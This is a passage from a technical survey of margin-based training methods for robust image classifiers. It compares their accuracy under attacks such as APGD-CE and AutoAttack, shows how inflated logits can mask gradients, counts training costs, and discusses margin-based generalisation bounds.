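where the matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives with respect to every pair of pixels. They minimise this quadratic within a size limit by solving its Lagrange dual, a convex problem with a single variable that sets the price of a larger perturbation. If the resulting image does not change the decision, they raise the limit slightly and try again.

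For the cat image with k = −10, the score difference along its line is 2 − 5t − 5t². At a budget of 0.2, the linearisation predicts a difference of 1, while the quadratic gives the correct value of 0.8. On a real network the quadratic is also an approximation, and H may not have the form that makes the original problem convex, so Qian and colleagues treat the dual solution as approximately optimal.

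The Hessian is also large, with about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3,072 for the gradient. Qian and colleagues suggest using the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces it with a matrix computed from the gradient alone, but they found that the resulting perturbations were easier to see.

In a network made only of ReLU and linear layers, the second derivatives of the scores are zero inside each polytope, so the extra term would contribute nothing. *TEAM* (2020), a second paper on the method, describes test networks that include a sigmoid layer, which has curvature.

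The published comparisons don't show how much the second-order term helps, because Qian and colleagues changed DeepFool's step from g·a/||a||² to g·a/||a||. For the cat image, this makes the first step 2 long instead of 0.4. On MNIST, the score-based attack succeeded on every image with an average l_2 size of 0.91, whereas DeepFool succeeded on 88% with an average of 1.66. On CIFAR-10, the score-based attack's average was 0.29 and DeepFool's was 0.16, but DeepFool succeeded on only 81% of the images. Qian and colleagues recommend their attack for adversarial training, but these tests attacked networks that were already trained, so they don't establish that training on second-order perturbations produces larger margins.

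### Recent single-step training and gradient penalties

The strongest recent single-step results combine FGSM with a penalty on how much the scores change. Pan penalises the squared difference between the scores for the clean and the perturbed image. To first order, the change in each score is ∇f_j·δ, so this acts as a gradient penalty in the direction of the attack without requiring second-order gradients. Another term penalises the same differences across the whole batch.

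On CIFAR-10, this training still collapsed in two of four runs. Pan therefore keeps a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a brief drift. If validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value, training resets the weights to that average. The table compares the method's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 with that of PGD training with averaged weights.

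| Dataset | Single-step training with resets | PGD with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.77% |

None of the runs with resets collapsed, but only one of the four on CIFAR-10 needed a reset, and none did on the other datasets. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The results are also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one test, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% robust accuracy, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by an epoch and led to 7.94%. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights also drift towards the collapsed state.

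On full ImageNet, penalising the gradient norm at the original images alone comes fairly close to adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) reached 52% robust accuracy with this penalty, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training with three-step PGD. The penalty took 60% as much computation as the adversarial training.

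Researchers had generally considered such penalties much weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function: the penalty works well on modern vision transformers with smooth activations, but poorly with ReLUs. The geometry described in the earlier sections probably explains this. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump at the boundary of a polytope, so the slope just beyond the boundary may be large even if the gradient at the image is small. With smooth activations the gradient changes gradually, so lowering it at the image is more likely to lower it nearby. They also found that robustness improved significantly when they trained the gradients to concentrate on the edges of objects in the image, without penalising the gradient norm.

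## Which of these methods withstand strong attacks, and what do they cost to train?

The Elsayed loss and DyART both aim for larger margins, but they differ in how they estimate the margin, weight the images and update the network's parameters. To learn which of these differences make a network robust, Brooks and colleagues started with the Elsayed loss and added parts of DyART one at a time, training a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 for each version.

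### From the Elsayed loss to DyART in steps

They tested four additions: a "burn-in" period of ordinary training before the margin loss takes effect, DyART's exponential cost function, the distance found by FAB in place of the linearised margin, and DyART's soft boundary. They also simplified both methods, applying the Elsayed loss only at the input layer and only to the highest-scoring rival class, and running DyART without the weight averaging that Xu and colleagues had used.

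For each version, Brooks and colleagues searched over settings such as the learning rate. The table shows the networks that did best under APGD-CE with l_infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. λ is the weight of the margin term.

| Training | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss | 14.29% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss, burn-in | 27.64% | 0% |
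| Elsayed loss, burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 25 | 26.78% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss, burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Elsayed loss, FAB distance | 5.40% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss, FAB distance, soft boundary | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The network trained with the Elsayed loss, burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential cost is the most accurate under APGD-CE alone, almost 16 points ahead of DyART. Under AutoAttack, it classifies 13 of the 10,000 test images correctly, while DyART's network classifies 3,324 correctly.

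Brooks and colleagues credit the exponential cost with much of the improvement under APGD-CE, because it penalises small margins more. But at λ = 25 it did slightly worse than burn-in alone, and accuracy jumped only when they raised λ to 1,000. With DyART's settings, the exponential cost weights the images almost as evenly as the original hinge does. They did not try the hinge with λ = 1,000, so the jump may come entirely from the larger λ.

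A more accurate margin did not help either. With FAB's distance, the network did worse under APGD-CE than with the plain Elsayed loss, although FAB takes far more computation. The hinge may be the reason. It weights all images below the target equally, so a more accurate distance can change which images contribute to the weight update but doesn't correct the update's direction.

### What a gap between the two attacks means

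AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, so accuracy under AutoAttack can never exceed accuracy under APGD-CE. The gap consists of images on which APGD-CE failed but at least one of the other three attacks succeeded. For the network with 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE, there are 4,913 such images, all with margins of at most 8/255.

Small gaps are normal. Croce and Hein ran both tests on many published CIFAR-10 networks, including several trained with methods from the earlier sections and one by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Atzmon's method increases the distance from each image to a point on the decision boundary, which need not be the nearest one. The perturbation size was 8/255 (about 0.0314), except for TRADES and Atzmon's network, where it was 0.031.

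| Training | Accuracy first reported | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity penalty (Qin and colleagues) | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| FGSM with random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% |
| MMA | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.44% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% |

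Most of these gaps are between 0.7 and 3.2 points, but MMA has a gap of 8.7 points and Atzmon's network has one of 39.5. DyART's gap of 0.3 points in the study by Brooks and colleagues is unusually small, and the heavily weighted Elsayed loss has a gap of 49.1 points, which is larger than any in the table.

A large gap shows that APGD-CE failed, but the network may still have some robustness. Atzmon's network has 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and half of that robustness is real. The networks trained with the Elsayed loss have almost no real robustness at this perturbation size.

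### Are inflated scores to blame?

The scores may overstate robustness. Because the denominator in the Elsayed loss is frozen, larger logits can lower the loss without moving the boundary, and very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. An l_infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 at a logit margin of about 17, which removes that class's contribution to the gradient. The rival probabilities round to zero at a margin of roughly 90 to 100. Beyond that, the attack fails and the test counts the image as robust.

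Croce and Hein demonstrated this on Atzmon's network. At the original logit scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 changed no decisions but left far fewer zero entries, and the same attack then estimated the network's robustness much more accurately. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise reports that accuracy under PGD changes clearly when the logits are rescaled by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

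The other attacks in AutoAttack avoid this problem. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same perturbation when all logits are multiplied by a positive constant, because it works with score differences and their gradients. The targeted APGD uses a variant of the difference-of-logits ratio, which for a correctly classified image is

−(f_y − f_second) / (f_y − f_third)

where f_second and f_third are the second- and third-highest scores. For the cat image, whose dog and truck scores are 2 and 3 lower, this is −2/3. It is still −2/3 after multiplying every score by 1,000.

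When Brooks and colleagues raised λ from 25 to 1,000, accuracy under APGD-CE rose sharply but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near zero, which fits this explanation. In the earlier example where training could change only the scale of the logits, the frozen term made that scale grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. By the same calculation, this increase in λ multiplies the eventual growth by about √40 ≈ 6.3. DyART also used λ = 1,000, but it updates the weights at the boundary, where multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on the margin term.

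This evidence is still circumstantial, because Brooks and colleagues do not report the size of the logits or the results of AutoAttack's individual attacks. The weight decay they used may have kept the logits too small for the gradient to vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD-CE would test the explanation with little computation. If accuracy then fell to near zero, the scale of the logits would be the cause.

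If it did not fall, another possible cause would be that the simplified Elsayed loss enlarges the distance only to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival class, so the boundaries with other classes may stay close. An attack on the cross-entropy loss mostly moves the input towards the probable rivals, whereas the targeted attacks in AutoAttack try nine rivals in turn and would find a nearby boundary with an improbable one.

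Logits can also be too small for a cross-entropy attack to work well. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the boundary, with nearness measured by how few PGD steps change the decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that PGD overstates GAIRAT's robustness, and that multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack reveals this. Larger logits make the attack concentrate on one rival class. In the cat example, the loss gradient gives the direction towards the dog class 2.7 times the weight of the direction towards the truck class. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this ratio to about 22,000.

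Rescaling doesn't uncover every weakness. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Accuracy tended to fall at larger factors for GAIRAT and for MAIL, which weights images by a margin computed from the network's outputs. But for the paper's own method, AutoAttack found perturbations that the rescaled PGD attack missed. Xu and colleagues measured GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack at 38.16%, 15 points below ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of network. Focusing on vulnerable images can therefore reduce robustness when vulnerability is measured poorly.

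### What makes DyART different

Brooks and colleagues "suspect" that DyART withstands AutoAttack because it computes the gradient of the margin more accurately. They present this as a finding in their conclusions, but no two rows of their table differ only in how that gradient is computed. The versions with FAB apparently kept the Elsayed loss's λ of 25, whereas DyART used a λ of 1,000 and the exponential cost. DyART also discards boundary points of poor quality. A direct test would replace DyART's weight update with the frozen one and change nothing else.

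The mathematics supports their explanation, because the frozen update at the input can point in the wrong direction even for a linear classifier. Xu and colleagues also measured which way the boundary moves during a single update of an ordinarily trained network. For images with margins below 4/255, the boundary moved closer to the image in 29.2% of cases under adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART.

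Two other results suggest that the exact gradient is not essential. MMA drops a coefficient from it and still keeps more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. DyART's gradient is also approximate, because the formula assumes that the search has found a locally nearest boundary point. At such a point in the l_infinity norm, every pixel that has moved by less than the full distance must have a gradient of zero. Otherwise, moving that pixel further would reach the boundary with a smaller overall change. Xu and colleagues found that almost no boundary point met this condition after 20 search steps, so DyART does not require it.

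DyART, MMA and adversarial training all compute the weight update at a perturbed image. The Elsayed loss uses only the scores and gradients at the original image, where a network can look robust even if it isn't robust further away. This difference may matter more than the accuracy of the margin gradient. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is an exception, since it also acts only at the original images and works well on ImageNet. However, that penalty works poorly with ReLUs, and it differentiates the input gradient, which the frozen Elsayed loss avoids.

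Even DyART failed in one case. Besides the networks in the table, Brooks and colleagues report the network with the highest clean accuracy for each method. DyART's had 18.77% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. An accurate margin gradient therefore does not guarantee robustness.

Model selection may also have widened the gaps. Choosing the settings with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE favours networks on which that attack fails, whether or not they are robust. Choosing by AutoAttack would take much longer, but it might have found a version of the Elsayed loss with some real robustness.

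The study tests one fairly small architecture on one dataset and does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. It also includes no network trained with PGD or TRADES, so it cannot show whether DyART's 33.24% is good for a VGG-16.

The Elsayed loss may have enlarged the margins even though accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% at 8/255. If it had raised every l_infinity margin from 1/255 to 5/255, AutoAttack would still have found a successful perturbation for every image. Tests at several smaller perturbation sizes would show whether the margins grew.

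### The earlier robustness claims

Elsayed and colleagues based their claims on FGSM and its iterated form. On ImageNet, with an FGSM perturbation of 0.1, their network kept 44% accuracy, compared with 33% for the network trained with cross-entropy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this perturbation is more than six times the 4/255 at which AutoAttack reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 27.6% accuracy. An ordinary network could not keep 33% accuracy against a strong attack of this size, so these figures mostly reflect the weakness of FGSM.

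Their tests with transferred perturbations are more convincing. On MNIST, they computed perturbations of size 0.1 against a cross-entropy network and applied them to other networks. Accuracy was 67% for another cross-entropy network and 90% for the best margin network. Gradient masking cannot explain the margin network's higher accuracy, because the attack never used that network's gradients. But a transferred perturbation is usually far from the worst one for the network it is applied to, so 90% may greatly overstate the margin network's robustness.

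Deep Defense and AMM both train against DeepFool, whose steps stay the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. Both methods are therefore less exposed to inflated scores. However, DeepFool can overestimate the margin, which leaves some doubt about both methods.

Their gains are also too small to show up at 8/255. Yan and colleagues report that AMM raised the average l_2 distance for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 from 0.16 to 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the corresponding l_infinity distances are about 0.7/255 and 1.5/255. One network can therefore have twice the margin of another even though both have close to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

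MMA's accuracy fell much less under AutoAttack for l_2 perturbations than for l_infinity perturbations. Ding and colleagues reported 66.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l_2 perturbations of length 0.5, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.09%. Adversarially trained networks in the same comparison reached 66.4% to 69.2%.

Methods that make the loss more linear or less curved also kept most of their reported accuracy under strong attacks (see the penalties of Qin and colleagues and of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in the table above). Where verification proves that the MMR networks from the third section are robust, a stronger attack cannot change the result.

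### Counting passes through the network

Most of the training time goes into forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The table lists the number of passes for each batch of images and the measured training times as multiples of ordinary training time. DyART's pass counts are approximate minimums.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative time |
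|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsayed loss | 1 | 1, plus 1 per rival class | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | – |
| AMM, up to 6 DeepFool steps | 1 per step | 1 per step and class considered, plus 1 through the whole calculation | 6 to 14 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 11 | 11.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |
| DyART, 10 search steps | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| DyART, 20 search steps | 23 | 23 | 25 |

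The times for PGD, TRADES and DyART come from Xu and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images. An ordinary update took 46 milliseconds, an update with PGD took 531, and an update with DyART's 20 steps took 1,171. The figures for the Elsayed loss and AMM come from other networks and hardware, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

For DyART, ten more search steps added 428 milliseconds, so each step takes about as long as an ordinary update. The other 315 milliseconds or so, which include checking the boundary points and updating the weights, do not depend on the number of steps. MMA's search runs PGD and then bisection, which needs only forward passes, so MMA should take a little longer than adversarial training with the same number of PGD steps.

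The soft boundary keeps DyART's training time manageable. With it, a 20-step search takes 20 backward passes on any dataset, whereas standard FAB would take 200 on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues call the method of Elsayed and colleagues "computationally prohibitive" because it requires the Hessian. That objection applies to differentiating the whole linearised margin, which requires second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid these by treating the denominator as a constant in the update. They measured training that was only 20% to 60% slower than with cross-entropy, with about 60% on ImageNet. Using a single rival class on ImageNet also saved time, and they report that adding more did not improve the results.

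Even the complete derivative is feasible to compute, because backpropagation can differentiate the gradient norm without writing out the Hessian. AMM does this through up to six linearisations, and Yan and colleagues used it on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. AMM needed two to four times the memory of ordinary training, as well as the extra time shown in the table. To limit this overhead, they recommend starting from an already trained network, which needs far fewer epochs.

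The two groups disagree about how much freezing the denominator hurts results. Elsayed and colleagues found that on MNIST, training their loss without freezing it made a minimal difference to accuracy but used much more memory. Yan and colleagues found that second-order gradients accounted for most of AMM's improvement on MNIST. The losses differ in several ways, and neither comparison used a strong attack.

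Tuning adds to the difference in training time. Brooks and colleagues could run a full search over learning rates, batch sizes and λ for the Elsayed loss, but for DyART they ran only three epochs with the margin term in the first round and then retrained the ten most promising settings for 200 epochs. They took the rest of DyART's settings from Xu and colleagues, who had chosen them for a different architecture, so better tuning might raise its 33.24%.

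The Elsayed loss is by far the fastest margin-enlarging method in the table, but it gave almost no robustness under AutoAttack at 8/255. FGSM training needs slightly more computation, and its variants reach 43% to 48% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 when they avoid catastrophic overfitting. DyART takes about twice as long per update as adversarial training with ten-step PGD, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher in tests by Xu and colleagues.

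### How much comes from data and larger networks?

Differences in training data can outweigh the differences between these methods. Xu and colleagues retrained DyART with ten million additional images generated by a diffusion model. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%. This 9.2-point gain is more than twenty times DyART's lead over TRADES on the original data. They used a network of the same size but trained it for 1,200 epochs instead of 200, with batches four times as large.

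The 63.89% result dates from 2023 and is not the current record for CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues did not retune DyART for the larger dataset, and they note that earlier work with generated images trained for even longer. They consider extra data a separate improvement that any of the training methods can use.

Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison showed a similar pattern. The two most robust CIFAR-10 networks, at 59.53% and 56.03%, were both trained with additional data. The next, at 54.92%, had been pretrained on other images. The best network without additional data or pretraining reached 53.42%.

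On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which scored 27.6%, was the only network in that comparison tested against l_infinity perturbations. The 56% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cited for adversarial training in 2024 comes from work on modern vision transformers, so the architecture differs as well as the training method.

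## What do larger margins do to accuracy on ordinary inputs?

A network puts a new image in the same class as a training image if the distance between them is less than the training image's margin. Larger margins might therefore help the network classify new, unperturbed images correctly. In experiments, moderate increases in margin usually leave accuracy on unperturbed images unchanged or raise it slightly, but the much larger increases needed to withstand strong attacks lower it.

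### The bound of Xu and Mannor

In *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), Xu and Mannor turned this idea into a theorem that bounds the generalisation error. This error is the difference between a classifier's error rate on its training set and its expected error rate on new inputs from the same source.

Suppose every training image has a margin greater than γ, and we divide the input space into cells at most γ across without looking at the training set. If a new image falls into the same cell as a training image, the network gives both the same answer. If they also share a true label, the network is right about both or wrong about both. Generalisation error can then arise only because the training set contains too many images from some cells and too few from others.

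The number of cells depends on the covering number N(γ/2), the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the input space. With two classes, each cell counts twice, so K = 2N(γ/2). As Yan and colleagues state the result, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

generalisation error ≤ √( (2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / n )

Larger margins allow larger cells, which reduces K and lowers the bound. For data that vary along k dimensions, *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) gives a covering number of (C/r)^k for balls of radius r, where C is a constant, so doubling the margin divides K by 2^k.

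The same exponent makes the bound useless for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bound is below 100% only if K is below about 36,000. If every training image had an l_infinity margin just above 8/255, and the images varied along only two directions, each with a range of 1, covering this square would take 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells. Each cell counts once for each of the 10 classes, so K would be 10,240 and the bound would be 53%. With three directions the bound would be 301%, and real images vary along far more than three.

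The bound also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so a single image near the boundary forces small cells everywhere. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes bounds of this type as generally not tight, because the covering numbers can be large. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) weakens the dependence on √K by using the actual training sample.

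Even a tight bound would limit only the gap between training and test error. If enlarging the margins makes a network misclassify more training images, the gap can shrink while the test error rises.

### Training with few images or wrong labels

The bound has n in the denominator, which suggests that margins matter most when training images are scarce. Experiments by Elsayed and colleagues fit this. On MNIST, their margin loss beat cross-entropy at every reduced training-set size, and its lead grew as the set shrank. With 68 images, the l_infinity version was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the l_1 version led by 2.5 points with both 5% and 1% of the data.

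The 68-image result is less practical than it sounds, because someone with only 68 labelled images could not tune a network the way Elsayed and colleagues did. They set aside 5,000 labelled images for choosing settings such as dropout and the target margin, and the 68 images are 0.125% of the 55,000 that remained.

They also replaced a share of the MNIST labels with wrong ones. With 80% of the labels wrong, the l_2 version reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. Such high accuracy is possible because the errors were random, so each digit's correct label, at 20%, was still more common than any single wrong label, at about 9%.

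A margin penalty could help with mislabelled training images because they are hard to fit with a large margin. A 3 labelled as an 8 usually has correctly labelled 3s nearby, and a network that fits them all needs a boundary between them. Mouton found that mislabelled training images have small margins in networks that have fitted them. Penalising small margins increases the loss for such a fit, though Elsayed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

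The results depended on the choice of norm. The l_infinity version was the best one with 68 training images, but slightly worse than cross-entropy with wrong MNIST labels. Versions that enlarged margins at all layers consistently beat those that enlarged them only at the input, so the input margin alone does not explain the gains. Adversarial training did not help with either few training images or wrong labels.

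Yan and colleagues ran similar tests with AMM, using the fully connected MNIST network described earlier. The AMM network trained on 20,000 images had a test error of 1.54%, compared with 1.81% for an ordinary network trained on all 60,000. When they gave 55,000 of the 60,000 images random labels, the AMM network's error stayed below 10%, while the ordinary network's exceeded 40%.

That last gap is probably due as much to the ordinary network as to AMM. A random label is correct one time in ten, so about 82.5% of the labels were wrong, close to the 80% in the other experiment. In that experiment, cross-entropy alone had an error of only 6.1%. Elsayed and colleagues used a convolutional network and tuned its dropout and weight decay, whereas Yan and colleagues compared AMM with a network that had no special protection against wrong labels.

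According to Guo and Zhang, Sokolić and colleagues used Xu and Mannor's result to justify a related method, which penalises the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. This penalty also improved test accuracy.

### Full training sets

The advantage of the Elsayed loss over cross-entropy disappeared when networks were trained on all the data with correct labels. Both losses reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, around 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

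AMM did better, lowering the test error in all 24 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows one network for each dataset. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Error, ordinary training | Error, AMM | Growth in average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87% | 0.56% | 2.1 times |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 1.72% | 1.63% | 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 2.0 times |
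| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.70% | 26.54% | 2.3 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 2.1 times |

The average distance roughly doubled in every row, but the error fell by more than a third on MNIST and by less than a hundredth on CIFAR-100. Margin growth therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy will improve. Architecture also matters. On CIFAR-100, a network-in-network gained 3.26 points, twenty times as much as the ResNet-56.

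Accuracy improved in all 24 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but many of the individual differences are small. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.21 points is 21 test images, and Yan and colleagues report variation between runs only for MNIST. On ImageNet, they took networks that others had trained and trained them with AMM for another 10 or 20 epochs. The ordinary networks apparently did not receive this extra training, which could account for some of the gain.

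### Do margins predict test accuracy?

If larger margins improve generalisation, measuring networks' margins should reveal which ones generalise well. Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. According to Mouton, they computed linearised margins at three evenly spaced hidden layers in each network. They divided these margins by the overall spread of the layer's activations to remove the effect of its scale. A linear regression on summary statistics of the resulting margins predicted the gap between training and test accuracy very well, even for networks not used to fit it.

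Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, point out that this method worked when the networks all had the same depth. When depth varies, it is unclear which layers to use in the regression.

A 2020 competition set a harder test, in which competitors had to rank the networks within each of eight groups without seeing test data. The groups differed in dataset or architecture, and Mouton later used the same networks to check the linear estimate. All the networks had at least 99% training accuracy, but their test accuracy varied widely, for example from 66.8% to 86.3% among the VGG-style networks for CIFAR-10.

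The score measures how much information a ranking gives about which of two networks generalises better, after accounting for their training settings. A setting such as dropout might change both the margins and the test accuracy without one causing the other, so the score compares networks with the same values for two settings. The final score is the lowest result across all pairs of settings. A score of 0 means the ranking gives no information, and 100 is the maximum.

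Competitors could develop their measures on four groups of networks, while the organisers held back the other four. The figures for the input margin and noise stability come from Morwani and colleagues, and Mouton collected the rest.

| Measure | Development groups | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised input margin | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Stability of each layer under random noise | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Hidden margin at the first layer, normalised | 27.3 | 7.6 |
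| Hidden margin on augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Hidden margin on blends of two images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Clustering of hidden activations, combined with accuracy on blended images | 19.9 | 22.9 |

The linearised input margin, which the Elsayed loss enlarges when applied at the input, predicted almost nothing. Hidden margins scored much higher, but their scores fell by more than half on the held-out groups. The winning entry, in the last row, did not use margins. Mouton warns that scores published after the competition, including the one for the first hidden layer, may reflect tuning on the held-out groups.

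Mouton's tests confirmed that input margins generally fail to predict generalisation on this benchmark. Error in the linear estimate could contribute, but a more basic problem is that an input margin measures the distance to the boundary in whichever direction is shortest. If natural images hardly vary in that direction, the boundary can be close without any ordinary test image crossing it.

Mouton therefore restricted the search to the dataset's leading principal components, the directions along which its images vary most. These "constrained margins" were generally more predictive than any other margin measure, and on this benchmark they also outperformed the other measures of the time. The distance to the boundary seems to matter for ordinary accuracy mainly in directions along which real images vary.

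Comparisons of ordinary ImageNet networks are also inconclusive. Mouton cites a study of 18 networks by Su and colleagues, in which the more accurate networks were easier to attack, and a study of eight networks by Rozsa and colleagues, in which the more accurate ones were harder to attack.

### The cost of resisting strong attacks

The networks that Brooks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show a clear loss of clean accuracy once margins are large enough to withstand AutoAttack:

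| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss | 87.35% | 0% |
| Elsayed loss, burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 0.13% |
| DyART, settings with the highest clean accuracy | 84.89% | 0.01% |
| DyART, most robust settings | 72.81% | 33.24% |

The most robust network misclassifies 27% of unperturbed images, compared with 11% after ordinary training. Losing clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness, since the network in the third row lost 5.6 percentage points and still classified only 13 images correctly under attack.

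VGG-16 is a fairly small network, and larger ones seem to lose less accuracy. Yan and colleagues note that the best clean accuracy reported for MMA on CIFAR-10 was 89.4%, which is still more than six points below the figure of about 95.8% for an ordinarily trained network.

AMM avoided such a loss, but it targeted a much smaller margin. By the previous section's rough conversion, its ResNet-56 had an average l_infinity margin of about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10, less than a fifth of the 8/255 used to test DyART. The two results are compatible because doubling a very small margin can improve accuracy slightly, even though a margin several times larger reduces it.

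### Minimum margin and average margin

Yan and colleagues instead attribute MMA's lower clean accuracy to its maximising the average margin, whereas the theory concerns the minimum margin. Wu and Yu argue more broadly, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that ordinary training achieves high accuracy by increasing the minimum margin, and that this lowers the average margin and therefore the network's robustness.

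Raising the average margin can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as the two narrow strips of points from the section on repeated linearisation show. A vertical boundary gives every point a margin of about 1. Tilting it by 14 degrees towards the diagonal raises the average margin to 1.21 but lowers the smallest margin to 0.49. Training accuracy stays the same because all the points are still on the correct side, but a new point just beyond the near end of a strip is now more likely to be misclassified.

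The conflict depends on the shape of the data. If both strips covered the same vertical range, the vertical boundary would maximise both the minimum and the average.

Mickisch and colleagues found that the average DeepFool distance fell during most of ordinary training while test error was still improving, which partly fits the argument. The claim about the minimum margin is harder to check in a deep network because it concerns the training image closest to the decision boundary, and an attack gives only an upper bound on that image's margin.

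Clean accuracy depends on the size of the margins as well as on how training combines them. It fell when Ding and colleagues raised MMA's maximum margin and left the rest of the objective unchanged. Averaging alone does not explain MMA's loss of accuracy, because Deep Defense also averages over all images and its clean accuracy did not fall. Deep Defense does, however, give more weight to small margins.

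### Margins that grow too far

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training enlarges the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to this excess.

Suppose that moving a cat picture in one direction gradually turns it into a dog, and that a person would change their answer at a distance of 0.5. Moving the network's boundary from 0.1 to 0.4 protects the cat picture without mislabelling any dogs. Moving it on to 0.7 makes the network call some dogs cats. Adversarial training with a fixed budget has no term that stops the boundary at the right place. Ding and colleagues found training images whose margins had grown past the budget.

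Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli use Helper-based Adversarial Training, which adds deliberately mislabelled examples during training, to limit the excess margin. They report a notable improvement in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness, so at least part of the usual drop in accuracy is avoidable.

Some of the accuracy lost to larger margins may be unavoidable. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, the boundary has to pass between them, so their margins can add up to at most D. No classifier can give both a margin of 8/255 if they are less than 16/255 apart. A network can then reach that margin for one image only by giving the other a smaller margin or the wrong label.
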